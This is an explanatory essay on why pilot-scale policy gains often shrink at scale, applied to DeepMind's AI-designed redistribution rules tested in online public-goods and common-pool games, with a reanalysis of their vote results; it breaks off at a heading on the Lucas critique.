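# Why small-scale wins for AI-designed policies may not survive scale-up

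## Pilots, scale-up and the ways an effect can shrink

Researchers have started to use AI systems to design economic rules, such as rules for sharing out a common fund, and to test those rules on people playing small games. In one experiment, the players voted for the AI's sharing rule over rules that humans had designed. A government might ask whether such a rule would work for a whole country. Economists have faced the same question many times with policies that didn't involve AI, such as preschools, smaller school classes, drug education and home visits to families with young children. When a policy does well in a small trial and a government adopts it for everyone, the benefits are often smaller than they were in the trial.

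### What a trial measures

Much of the evidence comes from randomized trials, in which researchers assign people, schools or villages by chance either to a policy or to a comparison group without it. Chance makes the two groups alike on average, so the policy probably caused a later difference between them. Outcomes have different units, so to compare them researchers often divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the outcome varies among people. If scores on a reading test have an SD of 15 points and a programme raises the average by 3 points, its effect size is 0.2 SD.

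A pilot is a small first trial of a policy, usually with close supervision and chosen participants. Scale-up means running the tested policy for a much larger population, usually through a government or a large agency. Before paying for that, a government wants to know the benefit-cost ratio, the money value of the benefits divided by the cost. A ratio above 1 means the policy returns more than it costs. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, argued for judging scale-up by benefits and costs together, whereas earlier research had looked almost entirely at benefits. Even if a policy keeps its full effect at scale, its costs can rise enough that it is no longer worth funding.

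This is also why economists separate external validity, which concerns whether an effect found with one group in one place appears with other groups elsewhere, from scaling, which concerns whether a policy's benefits hold up relative to its costs as it expands. John List, a University of Chicago economist, gave an example on the university's podcast Big Brains. He and two colleagues opened a preschool in Chicago Heights, a poor community near Chicago, and hired 30 teachers the way the local schools would have. The same programme might work just as well with 30 teachers in Dayton or Atlanta. But covering the Chicago area could take 30,000 teachers, and List did not believe that the same budget would hire 30,000 equally good ones. A programme can therefore work at a small scale in many cities and still fail in each of them when it is extended to all children. Similarly, even if small groups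 of players in a dozen countries voted for an AI-designed sharing rule, their votes would not show what happens when millions live under it.

### Five sources of voltage drop

List calls the loss of benefit relative to cost a "voltage drop", a metaphor from research on how programmes are put into practice. The wider term "voltage effect" covers changes in either direction, though Al-Ubaydli, Lai and List note in *A Simple Rational Expectations Model of the Voltage Effect* that effects mostly shrink.

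The standard illustration is a pair of American preschool programmes. Perry Preschool was a small, intensive programme for disadvantaged children, with a benefit-cost ratio of between roughly 7 and 10. Head Start is the largest early childhood programme in the United States, serving nearly a million children a year at a cost of more than $10 billion. *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (List, 2026) describes Head Start as inspired by Perry and reports that Head Start's modest cognitive gains had largely faded by third grade.

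The two results are only loosely comparable, because Perry's ratio rests on outcomes such as adult earnings, health and crime, while the disappointing Head Start result concerns cognitive gains in the early school years. List also notes in a footnote that Kline and Walters (2016) found Head Start raises test scores much more when compared with no preschool than with another preschool of similar quality. Head Start may therefore look weaker partly because more children in its comparison group attended other preschools.

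List sorts the causes of voltage drops into five: false positives, unrepresentative participants, unrepresentative conditions, limits on supply, and general equilibrium effects.

A pilot's result can also be a false positive, in which case there was no real effect to lose at scale. *Will It Scale?*, an essay by Omar Al-Ubaydli and List in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of D.A.R.E., an American programme meant to teach schoolchildren to resist drugs. An early study in Honolulu found that it worked, with an estimated 2 percent chance of a false positive. The government expanded the programme, and later studies found that it did not work. The car company Chrysler avoided the same mistake with an employee wellness scheme by running four pilots. The first showed less absenteeism, but the next three showed no effect.

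An effect can shrink when the people in the pilot differ from the people the policy will eventually reach. Early trials that found fortified salt reduced anaemia had sought out adolescent women, and a later study with a broader population found no effect. List worries about volunteers in preschool research, because families who sign up for a pilot tend to have steadier homes and children with stronger skills, and in List's model such children gain more from the same teaching. *Scaling Programs Effectively*, the Center for Global Development's review of two books on the subject, gives an opposite example. A daycare pilot might enrol the neediest children, who would otherwise spend the day in front of a television, while a national scheme would also take in children whose parents already pay for good daycare. Knowing that a sample is unusual is not enough to correct for it, since the effect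 shrinks in both examples even though the children in the preschool pilot were better off than the wider population and those in the daycare pilot were worse off.

Conditions also change at scale. According to List, a typical preschool pilot has teachers with master's degrees, one adult for every four children, and close monitoring by researchers. At scale, teachers have ordinary credentials and each adult often looks after eight or more children. Attendance was about 85 percent at Perry and is closer to 65 percent in Head Start. Sometimes the tested policy is barely implemented. After a large randomized trial of smaller classes in Tennessee gave promising results, the state gave its poorest districts money to reduce class sizes. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recount that the average class in those districts went from 26 students to 25, and test scores did not improve.

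When California cut class sizes across the state at once, it had to hire far more teachers, many of whom lacked experience or full certification. This reduced the benefit of the smaller classes, most of all in schools with many disadvantaged pupils. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, show that a similar loss can arise even when staff quality stays the same. They use a queue to model a programme in which participants call on a limited number of staff, such as nurses or tutors. Adding participants without adding staff congests the queue, and the average effect falls nonlinearly. The results of a comfortably staffed trial can therefore be a poor guide to how the same service will perform at a larger size.

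A policy can also become cheaper to supply as it expands. When American states expanded School-Wide Positive Behavioral Interventions and Supports, a school behaviour programme, they developed their own trainers and coaches, and the cost per school fell.

General equilibrium effects are changes in prices, wages or behaviour across a whole market, and they appear only when a policy is large. List saw one when he was chief economist of the ride-hailing company Uber. When the company let 5 percent of drivers in some markets receive tips through its app, those drivers worked more and earned more. When every driver in the market could receive tips, they all worked more, more of them drove around without passengers, and the gain in pay disappeared. The pilot's result was correct, but it could not have shown this effect because 5 percent of drivers were too few to create a surplus of cars.

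For preschool, the equivalent would be parents spending less on their children once the state provides a place, or the wage premium for skills falling once many more people have them. The Center for Global Development's review gives an estimate from India that a year of education raises earnings by about 13 percent, a return that drops by nearly half once many people get educated. A national redistribution rule is exposed to this kind of effect because it changes what everybody keeps at the same time.

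The list of five has changed over the years. The 2017 version, given in TMW Center's *An Economic Framework of Scaling*, had four categories and none for supply. Collins (2023), in *John List's The Voltage Effect*, a review of List's 2022 book, agreed with most of the advice but complained that an economist famous for running experiments was relying on experience. The complaint is fair, because although convincing examples support each cause, they don't establish how common each one is or that there are only five. The list works best as a set of things to check, which is roughly how List uses it in what he calls Option C thinking, where the likely problems of scale are built into the first experiment.

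### A benefit-cost ratio, before and after

List's 2026 paper also turns the argument into arithmetic. The model follows a child through two stages, from birth to 5 and from 6 to 18. At each stage:

new skill = A × (old skill)^β × (1 + I)^δ

A is the productivity of the whole process, and List uses it to represent programme quality. I is the amount invested in the child at that stage. The exponents β and δ lie between 0 and 1, so skill and investment both have diminishing returns.

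A preschool programme raises I in the first stage only. Feed the result of that stage into the next one, subtract the skill the child would have reached without the programme, and what remains is the gain in adult skill. Valuing the gain in earnings and dividing by the cost gives:

benefit-cost ratio = φ × A^(1+β) × [(1 + I)^(δβ) − 1] × E[θ^(β²)] ÷ (c × I)

Here φ converts skill into earnings, θ is the skill a child starts with, E is the average over enrolled children, and c is the cost of one unit of investment. Quality, A, is raised to the power 1 + β because it enters once in each stage.

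Take a pilot with a ratio of 8. Suppose that at scale quality falls by 30 percent, the cost of each unit rises by 50 percent, and nothing else changes. With β = 0.7, benefits shrink to 0.7^1.7 of what they were, or about 0.55, which brings the ratio from 8 down to about 4.4. Dividing by 1.5 for the higher cost leaves about 2.9. Nearly two-thirds of the original ratio has gone, and neither change looks outlandish taken alone. (The January 2026 working paper puts the pilot's overstatement of benefits in this case, 0.7^−1.7, at 2.1. The correct value is about 1.83. With 2.1 the final ratio would have been about 2.5.)

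A programme that returns 2.9 times its cost is still well worth having, so a policy can suffer a large voltage drop without failing. The same two changes would be much more worrying for a government that started from a ratio of 2.

The answer also depends on its assumptions. The 30 percent loss of quality is List's illustration, not a measurement. The 50 percent cost increase is the lowest in the range List gives; at the highest, costs triple and the final ratio is about 1.5. List's exponent applies the loss of quality to both stages of childhood, although the programme runs only in the first. If the loss applied only to the first stage, 78 percent of the benefits would remain instead of 55, and the final ratio would be about 4.2.

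List calculates that if poor attendance means children receive a quarter less of the programme, the effect falls by about 12 percent. But the amount they receive, I, also appears in the cost, so the formula treats each absence as saving the preschool money. With diminishing returns, the formula would therefore imply that poor attendance improves the ratio. Preschools pay their teachers whether or not children attend, and if the cost is held fixed, the ratio falls from 2.9 to about 2.6.

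List presents the formula as covering all five mechanisms, but it has no term for false positives or for general equilibrium effects, which List concedes are hard to reduce to a single number. Calculating 2.9 therefore means assuming that the pilot's result of 8 was real and that the wider economy did not react.

### Where "50 to 90 percent" comes from

List gives a range of 50 to 90 percent for the size of the problem in practice, but uses it for two different quantities. In the paper's introduction, it is the share of results that will lose voltage at scale. Later, it is the size of the loss, and List adds that a benefit-cost ratio of 8 in a pilot may really mean 2 to 4 at scale. Nine programmes in ten could lose something even if the typical loss was only 5 percent. The example also doesn't match the range, because a fall from 8 to between 2 and 4 is a loss of 50 to 75 percent. A 90 percent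 loss would leave a ratio of 0.8, which means the programme costs more than it gives back.

In both places List cites the 2022 book. The numbers probably come from an earlier report by Straight Talk on Evidence, a series from the evidence-based policy team at the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. List says the estimate covers fields from software development to medicine and education, and the report gives figures in the same range for those fields. Of 13,000 randomized trials at Google and Microsoft, 80 to 90 percent reportedly found no significant effect. In medicine, reviews found that later, more definitive trials overturned 50 to 80 percent of positive early results. The US Institute of Education Sciences commissioned randomized trials of 90 educational interventions, and close to 90 percent of the interventions showed weak or no positive effects.

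If that is the origin, the figure is poorly supported in both of its uses. These are counts of ideas that failed rigorous tests. None of the ideas was a policy that had succeeded in a pilot and was then measured again at scale. The medical figure comes closest because it starts from a positive result, but it counts second trials that contradicted the first, which is a problem of false positives rather than scale-up. A count of failures also can't show how much of an effect is lost. The counts do support the more modest claim that most new ideas disappoint under rigorous testing.

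The same report quotes the "iron law" that the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed in 1987: the expected net effect of any large social programme is zero. He meant programmes that established government agencies run across a region or a nation. He explicitly excluded small demonstrations and programmes run by their own designers, which suggests that success in those settings may not carry over to large programmes. Rossi later softened the law, citing programmes that did work. A later Straight Talk on Evidence report on randomized trials of 13 federal programmes still concluded that most were not making the progress people had hoped for.

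Following one programme as it grows gives better evidence of how much of the effect is lost. In a Jamaican trial, home visitors encouraged parents to play and talk with their young children. Fewer than 70 children received the visits, and the benefits were large and lasted into later life. The effect was more than two-thirds smaller with 700 children in Colombia, and smaller still with 70,000 in Peru, according to the Center for Global Development review. Weaker training and supervision are the most likely reason, though the Jamaican researchers may also have used more sensitive tests or counted only the families who actually received visits. The loss is within List's range, but this evidence comes from only one programme.

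Such comparisons are scarce. *Is There a Scale-up Penalty?*, a study of parent training in Norway, points out that people widely assume parenting programmes weaken as they spread, but researchers have rarely tested this. The few results are mixed. *The Case for Assessing and Reporting on Facilitator Fidelity* cites an evaluation in Scotland, where the parenting programme Triple P made no difference to children's mental health when delivered to the whole population. It also cites a study in England, where Triple P and another programme, Incredible Years, kept their benefits for children's behaviour and for parenting.

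## How an AI system designed redistribution rules that players voted for

The parenting and preschool programmes ran in real homes and schools before anyone expanded them, but the AI-designed sharing rule comes from an online game that strangers played in groups of four for about half an hour. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and at British universities set out to have an AI system design a rule for sharing a common fund, and to judge the rule by how many players voted for it. The team called the finished rule the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM, because economists use the word "mechanism" for a set of rules that turns people's choices into outcomes such as payments.

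### The game

The game is a variant of the public goods game, which economists have long used to study cooperation. It has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins and privately decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a sharing rule divides it among the players. Each player earns the coins they kept plus their payout from the fund.

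In the standard version, four players start with the same number of coins and split the fund equally. Each coin paid in becomes 1.6 coins, so every player, including the one who paid, receives 0.4. The giver therefore loses 0.6 of a coin for each coin contributed. The group earns the most when everyone pays in everything, but each player earns the most by paying in nothing and taking a share of what the others contribute. Contributions usually shrink as players learn this.

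Koster and colleagues made the problem harder by giving players unequal incomes in all but one version of the game. One player, the "head", received 10 coins every round. The other three, the "tails", each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the version. The head was chosen at random, and nobody's income changed during the session. When the tails received 2 coins, the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same) was 0.38, which the researchers liken to present-day Russia.

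Each session began with ten rounds of equal sharing, partly to let players see what free riding does. The group then played ten rounds under one rule and ten under a rival, with the order varied between groups. Players saw the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B", with no explanation of how either worked, so they had to judge from the payouts. They then voted, and played four more rounds for money under one of the two rules. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the votes, so three votes out of four gave a rule a 75 percent chance. Players therefore had no reason to vote for a rule they didn't want. They were people in the UK and the US who had signed up on crowdsourcing websites, and they earned up to £8.

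### Three ways to share a fund

For comparison the team took three rules from political philosophy. Let c be the coins a player pays in, e the coins the player received that round, and C the total that all four pay in. The payouts are:

- strict egalitarian: 1.6 × C ÷ 4
- libertarian: 1.6 × c
- liberal egalitarian: 1.6 × C × (c ÷ e) ÷ P, where P is the sum of c ÷ e over the four players

The strict egalitarian rule splits the common fund equally, as in the standard game. The libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution with its growth, so in effect there is no common fund. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the share of their income that players contribute, so someone who gives 4 coins out of 4 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. It follows the principle that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for where they started.

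Suppose the head has 10 coins and gives 2, while each tail has 4 coins and gives all 4. Their 14 coins grow to 22.4, and the table shows how each rule divides them. The last three columns show the head's total earnings for the round, including coins kept, if the head gives 2 coins, nothing or everything while the tails still give 4 each.

| Rule | Head's payout | Each tail's payout | Head's total, giving 2 | Giving 0 | Giving 10 |
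|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 5.6 | 5.6 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Libertarian | 3.2 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.4 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

The liberal egalitarian rule pays the tails generously but gives the head no reason to contribute. A head who gives nothing earns 10 coins, more than they would earn by giving 2 or all 10. This is a problem for the whole group because the head holds 10 of the 22 coins.

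Real players behaved much as the table suggests. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over the ten rounds under strict egalitarian sharing, and the head's contributions rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tails quickly learned to give, while the head's contributions stayed flat. The head also gave less when the tails were poorer. A designer who wants votes therefore has to avoid a collapse in giving, very unequal results, and a rich player who stops contributing.

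When all four players have the same income, the liberal egalitarian formula reduces to the libertarian rule, 1.6 × c, which matters for interpreting the votes.

### Training a network to win votes

Koster and colleagues had their AI system learn from games with virtual players, because learning by trial and error on real people would have taken millions of games. The virtual players are neural networks trained to imitate how people played in pilot games with roughly 4,000 participants. Each one takes in what all four players received, gave and got back in the latest round, keeps some memory of earlier rounds, and produces a probability for each number of coins it might give next.

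The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was relative payout, meaning the payout divided by the player's income. The team turned this into a formula for the chance of voting for rule A over rule B:

probability of voting for A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

R is the player's relative payout summed over the ten rounds. If rule A pays a player one round's income more than rule B over the whole game, the difference in R is 1 and the player has about an 80 percent chance of voting for A. That takes 4 extra coins for a tail who gets 4 coins a round, and 10 for the head. Winning a poor player's vote therefore takes fewer coins, and there are three poor players and one rich one. But a rule that simply moved the head's money to the tails would do badly, because the head would stop contributing and the payouts would shrink.

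Coins that a player keeps don't enter R, so the formula favours rules that draw coins into the fund, even though people also earn from what they keep. The formula held up reasonably well in the later experiments. According to the preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), relative payout was the only measure in the analysis that predicted votes in the match-ups with every rival rule.

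The designer was another neural network. It took in twelve numbers, which were each of the four players' income, contribution and the ratio of the two in the current round, and it output four shares of the fund that add up to 1. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, which improves a system by trial and error to raise a numerical score, in this case the expected number of virtual votes.

The team held a tournament to choose an opponent for the AI's rule. They treated the three philosophical rules as members of a larger family defined by two parameters. The first sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution or on the others', and the second sets whether contributions count in coins or as a share of income. Virtual players voted on pairs of rules from this family. The liberal egalitarian rule won and became the opponent, though it took only 53.3 percent of the votes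 against the libertarian rule.

Training then adjusted the designer's settings 10,000 times. For each adjustment, the computer simulated 512 games under the designer's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, counted the virtual votes, and shifted the settings slightly in the direction that would have won more votes. In total, it simulated over five million games under the designer's rules. The finished rule won between 51 and 52 percent of virtual votes against the liberal egalitarian rule in all five income conditions.

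Finally the team froze the rule, tested it on new people, added the results to the data for the virtual players, and repeated the cycle. HCRM is the product of several such rounds. (A later variant, HCMD-zero, begins with a random rule and needs no human-designed opponent.)

### The rule it learned

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, HCRM pays players by the share of their income that they give, but a player who gives less than about half gets almost nothing back. In the worked example, the head gave a fifth of 10 coins and would have received 1.4 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule, but close to zero under HCRM. HCRM thus combines redistribution towards the poor with a harsh penalty for free riding, which people in politics often treat as opposites. Across the games that people played, this gave a good balance between how much the group earned and how equal its members ended up.

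"About half" describes how the rule behaved in practice. It can't be a fixed threshold, because the four shares always add up to 1, so the whole fund is paid out even when everyone gives little. The network also treats the four player positions alike. If four players who each have 10 coins give one coin apiece, HCRM must pay each of them a quarter of the fund, or 1.6 coins, as an equal split would. HCRM penalizes giving little while others give more, which probably explains the preprint's remark that it leads head and tail players to compete to contribute.

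When players had equal incomes, the learned rule did more than return each player's contribution with its growth. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review from the same research group, says the rule overpaid those who gave more, presumably so that players who did not know the rule would learn sooner that contributing would earn them more.

Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the designer no memory, so it can't penalise players for what they did in earlier rounds. Its behaviour is simple enough to plot as a map, with the head's contribution on one axis and the tails' on the other. They regard this as a kind of transparency, and the behaviour can be described in words. But the map averages over the three tails, while the network responds to each of them separately, and there is no short formula for HCRM that a legislator could copy into a statute.

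### How people voted

In the main experiment HCRM won 66.2 percent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. The preprint breaks the votes down by income:

| Coins per round (head, then tails) | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% |
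| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% |

The first two results are solid, since HCRM won under every distribution of income. The third is much weaker than 54.5 percent suggests. First, the figure is slightly too high. The published paper reports 951 votes out of 1,744, but the rows of the preprint's table add up to 1,768 votes, and the paper's total of 4,776 participants is consistent only with that number. The correct share is 53.8 percent.

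Most of HCRM's margin over the liberal egalitarian rule comes from the bottom row, where everyone has 10 coins. The liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical in that case, so HCRM's 64.5 percent there is a second win over the libertarian rule. (The same contest produced 59.8 percent in the column beside it, which gives a sense of the noise in these numbers.) In the four versions with unequal players, HCRM received 711 of 1,396 votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, or 50.9 percent. Redistribution matters most when people are unequal, and in those games the AI-designed rule roughly tied with a one-line formula.

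Although the two rules tied overall, the vote varied with the level of inequality. HCRM did better with mild inequality, winning 54.5 percent of votes when the tails had 6 or 8 coins. For the two most unequal versions combined, the paper reports 47.4 percent and no reliable difference between the rules. However, the published tests were one-tailed, so they were designed to detect a win for HCRM but not a loss. When the tails had 2 coins, HCRM won 43.5 percent of 372 votes. That would be about 2.5 standard errors below half if the votes were independent, but people in the same group shared the same experience, so the evidence is weaker. The liberal egalitarian rule may well have been more popular where inequality was greatest.

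Koster and colleagues ran two further contests. In one, 57.2 percent of players preferred HCRM to a rule trained on simulated players who only maximize their own earnings. In the other, HCRM competed against human referees. The team recruited 61 former players for this role, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The referees practised on the virtual players and learned after each game how many votes they had won. New groups, with incomes of 10, 4, 4 and 4, then played one game under a human referee and one under HCRM without knowing which was which.

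HCRM won 62.4 percent of these votes in the published paper. The preprint gives 63.3 percent, or 62.2 percent counting only games that all four players finished. Speed can't explain the result, because the team slowed HCRM's decisions to human pace and it ended up slower than the referees. The referees' payouts depended less than HCRM's on what players gave. The referees were reluctant to leave a stingy head with almost nothing, and they paid the tails too little for giving generously from a small income.

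This is a fair test of whether HCRM beats an ordinary person's sense of what voters want. The researchers point out that the referees had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment. But the referees had practised on only three full games and a short refresher, while the network trained on five million games. None of them was a tax economist or had months to work on a proposal. In this income condition, HCRM won just 51.8 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian formula, so that formula would probably have beaten the referees too. Much of HCRM's advantage over people may come from applying a sensible rule consistently.

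### A fund that can run out

In the Democratic AI game, players receive new coins each round, however badly the group behaved in the last one. In many real funds, overspending this year leaves less for the next. Much of the same team studied this problem in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025; first released as a preprint in 2024).

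Four players share a pool of 200 units, shown on screen as a field of flowers. Each round, a "manager" offers every player some of the flowers. Players keep as many as they like and return the rest. The amount returned grows by 40 percent and goes back into the pool, which cannot exceed 200. The game ends if the pool reaches zero. Most games could last up to 40 rounds, though the players didn't know the number. To keep the pool from shrinking, they must return at least 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 71 percent, of what they receive and keep no more than 29 percent. Anyone who keeps more gains at the others' expense.

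A sample round in the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly a group can deplete its resource. The manager offers all 200 flowers, 50 to each player. One player returns 14, another returns 28, and two return nothing. The 42 returned flowers grow to 58.8, so the group has lost 70 percent of its resource.

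What happens next depends on the manager's rule. The hand-written rules in the study all followed one formula:

offer = w × R ÷ 4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of last round's returns)

R is the size of the pool, and w sets the balance between equal treatment and reward. With w = 1, each player now gets 14.7 flowers, including the two who gave nothing, so little stops those two from giving nothing again. With w = 0, the player who returned 14 gets 19.6, the player who returned 28 gets 39.2, and the other two get nothing. Those two then have nothing to return and never get another offer, so one selfish or careless round is enough to shut a player out for good.

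Both problems appeared with real players. The team ran 40 groups under each of four managers. Under the equal rule, only 5 percent of games reached round 40 with all four players still playing, compared with 30 percent under an even mixture of the two rules. Under the proportional rule, 60 percent of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players and often with only one.

The team trained the fourth manager, an AI system, on virtual players much as before, but with two changes. It had a memory, so it could take a game's history into account, and it was scored on the total coins the players kept over the whole game, not on votes. This manager produced about 150 percent more for the players than the proportional rule, the best of the hand-written ones. The results were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. It sustained 65 percent of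 games to the end. The paper says 55 percent "of these" still had all four players, which would be 36 percent of all games. But it may mean 55 percent of all games, since only that reading gives a whole number of games out of 40.

The AI manager's policy was moderately forgiving. When the pool was low, it directed resources to players who gave back, and as the pool filled, it shared them more equally. Players who returned nothing stopped receiving offers, typically for one to five rounds, and then received a fairly generous offer, large enough for them to start contributing again.

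Such a policy is hard to explain to the people living under it, so the researchers wrote a simple rule to imitate it. They kept the formula above but made w depend on the size of the pool, with w = (R ÷ 200)^22. They had tried many exponents on the virtual players and picked the one that earned the players the most. With this high exponent, the rule shares equally when the pool is full and quickly approaches the proportional rule as the pool shrinks. The weight on equal sharing is about a third at 190 flowers, about a tenth at 180, and practically zero at 150.

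In a test with new groups, players under the simple rule earned about as much as those under the AI manager, and their earnings were more equal. The team then retrained the AI on more human data and compared the two again, with 80 groups each. This time players earned somewhat more under the AI manager, but earnings were again more equal under the simple rule. Players clearly rated the simple rule higher, finding it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

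Those ratings should be interpreted with care because the groups received different instructions. Groups under the simple rule read that the manager would tend to give to everyone when flowers were plentiful and favour those who had returned most when flowers were scarce. Groups under the AI manager read only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible, a message the researchers deliberately kept vague. People may have liked the simple rule better because of what it did or because they had been told what it would do. Each group also rated only the manager it had just played with, so players weren't choosing between two managers they had tried.

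Whether the explanation is what wins people over may matter less to a government than to a psychologist. A rule that officials can explain has an advantage either way, and here it reduced earnings little or not at all. The AI's role was to search a large space of policies and find one that worked, and people then extracted the part they could understand. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) applies the same approach to players linked in networks and reduces what the AI planner learned to two simpler rules. Where some players have many more links than others, the simpler rule protects players at the edge of the network from poverty traps, redistributes away from the best-connected, and rewards contributions from those in between.

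The team also tested whether the AI manager's success depended on players being new to it. In a last experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the retrained AI manager or the proportional rule, and this time they were told how much everyone could safely keep. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the proportional rule. That is encouraging, although the three games fit into a single online session.

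### What the researchers claim for it

The DeepMind team, Koster and colleagues, wrote in 2022 that their results from these games don't support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They described Democratic AI as a research method and "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". In their view, an AI system can help develop a policy, but elected representatives still decide whether to adopt it. The preprint adds that people also have some control before that decision, because they choose the rival rules and study the economic effects of the policies the system produces.

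The researchers also warned that a system that maximizes votes can learn to serve a majority at the expense of a minority. They considered this less serious in their game because the outnumbered player was the rich one. A vote-maximizing rule for some other question could neglect a small group that is badly off. They suggested adding protections for minorities, like those in constitutions, to the score that the AI system maximizes, but they didn't test any.

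Two more of the researchers' open questions would come up at the start of any real policy. They don't know whether players would have voted differently had they known that one of the referees was an AI system, or whether people would respond the same way to a rule described to them in words. Players in the 2022 study got to know HCRM by playing ten rounds under it. Citizens normally hear about a tax or a benefit long before it affects them, and many form an opinion then.

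The team also listed the limits of the common-pool study. All the players lived in the UK or the US, and the researchers collected no information on age, gender or anything else that might make the policy work better for some people than for others. In the usual common-pool problem, such as a fishery, people take what they want, whereas in this study the manager decided how much each player could have. The researchers did not guarantee that the same principles would hold in more complex and natural settings. They suggested trying the method next in auctions, recommendation algorithms, incentives in online communities and amusement park queues, where a mistake would do little harm.

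*Deep mechanism design* raises two concerns that grow with the size of the population. Participants who know that their behaviour will be used to train a rule may change how they act to tilt it in their favour, and current methods do not guarantee protection against this. Imitating people's past behaviour also fails to capture cases where a whole group moves from one stable pattern to another, as when telephones became worth having once enough other people had one. A national redistribution rule could cause such a shift, and virtual players trained on earlier games would not predict it.

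The review describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and reports that researchers themselves consider AI-designed mechanisms unready for real use, especially in sensitive areas such as redistributing wealth. As of early December 2026, no government, charity or company appears to have run a field trial of a redistribution rule designed this way.

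## Simulated people and the policies designed for them

HCRM won votes from real people, but the network that designed it learned almost entirely from simulated people. The main reason is cost. For a later variant of the method, described in *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) spent about $40,000 on 414 groups of four players, or roughly $97 a group. At that price, running the five million simulated games behind HCRM with real people, each paired with a game under the rival rule, would have cost about $500 million.

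Using simulated people avoids this cost, but the designer then learns to make rules that work well in the simulation. Where real people differ from simulated ones, those rules can work less well for the public.

### A rule made for selfish players

Koster and colleagues tested this risk in the contest where 57.2 percent of 736 players preferred HCRM to a rule trained on selfish virtual players. The two rules were otherwise trained in the same way. If real players mostly maximize their own earnings, the second rule should have done as well as HCRM, and human data would be unnecessary.

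When incomes were unequal, the rule designed for selfish players gave most of the payouts to the three poorer players and neglected the richer one. When real people played, the richer player soon stopped contributing. The poorer players lost out too, even in the most unequal games, where they had the most to gain from the richer player's money.

When all four players had the same income, HCRM took 47.9 percent of the votes, a statistical tie. When incomes were unequal, its share was close to 60 percent, assuming the five income versions had similar numbers of players. Selfish players were therefore an adequate substitute for people when incomes were equal, but a poor one when they were unequal.

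The experiment shows that the choice of simulated players changed the policy and lost it votes, but not which difference from real people caused this. A selfish head player also has good reason to stop paying into a fund that returns almost nothing, so selfishness alone can't explain the failure. The simulated players may also have learned at a different pace from people, or voted differently.

### A model that needs its own policy

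Imitating people is hard because they behave differently under different rules. *Deep mechanism design* describes this as a general paradox of the field. Designers need a good model of people to find a good policy, but to build that model they need to see how people behave under the policy. For example, nobody can observe how a stingy head reacts to losing almost the whole payout until a rule imposes that loss.

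HCMD-zero addresses this with the same cycle of human games and retraining that produced HCRM, but starting from a random rule. In each round, new groups of people play two games under the current rule and vote for the one they preferred. The games differ only through chance variation in how people play, but the votes still show which outcomes people like. The virtual players learn from all the games so far to imitate both contributions and votes. The designer then competes for virtual votes against a copy of itself, and the next groups of people play under the improved rule. The process ends when new versions no longer beat old ones.

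Long training within a round takes the rule far from anything people have experienced, so the virtual players' responses there are guesswork. Shorter training limits the guesswork but requires more rounds of paid players. The team allowed 2,000 adjustments in each round except the last, which had 10,000.

People's behaviour changed along with the rule. Virtual players built after the second round predicted fourth-round contributions with 23.3 percent more error than virtual players whose training included the fourth round. For those built after the third round, the error was 13.8 percent higher, though they also had more data to learn from, which may explain part of the improvement. The rule also became harsher. In one situation where the tails had 8 coins and gave only 2, a head who gave nothing received about 17 percent of the fund under the fourth version of the rule and 6.1 percent under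 the seventh.

After seven rounds and 1,656 players, the process arrived at a rule much like HCRM using about a quarter of the human games. In the final test, the rule won 54.3 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian formula. The p-value was just under 0.06, narrowly missing the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. *Deep mechanism design* describes the rule as more popular than strong human-designed policies, a slightly stronger claim than this result supports.

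Besides the $40,000, the method required people to play under a random rule and then under a series of unfinished ones. In an online game they lose a few coins, but a government would have to impose half-designed tax laws on the public and observe the results. Balaguer and colleagues accept that their method is viable only where it is safe to gather data under unfinished policies. For real problems, they suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance, perhaps by starting from simulated data.

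### The Lucas critique

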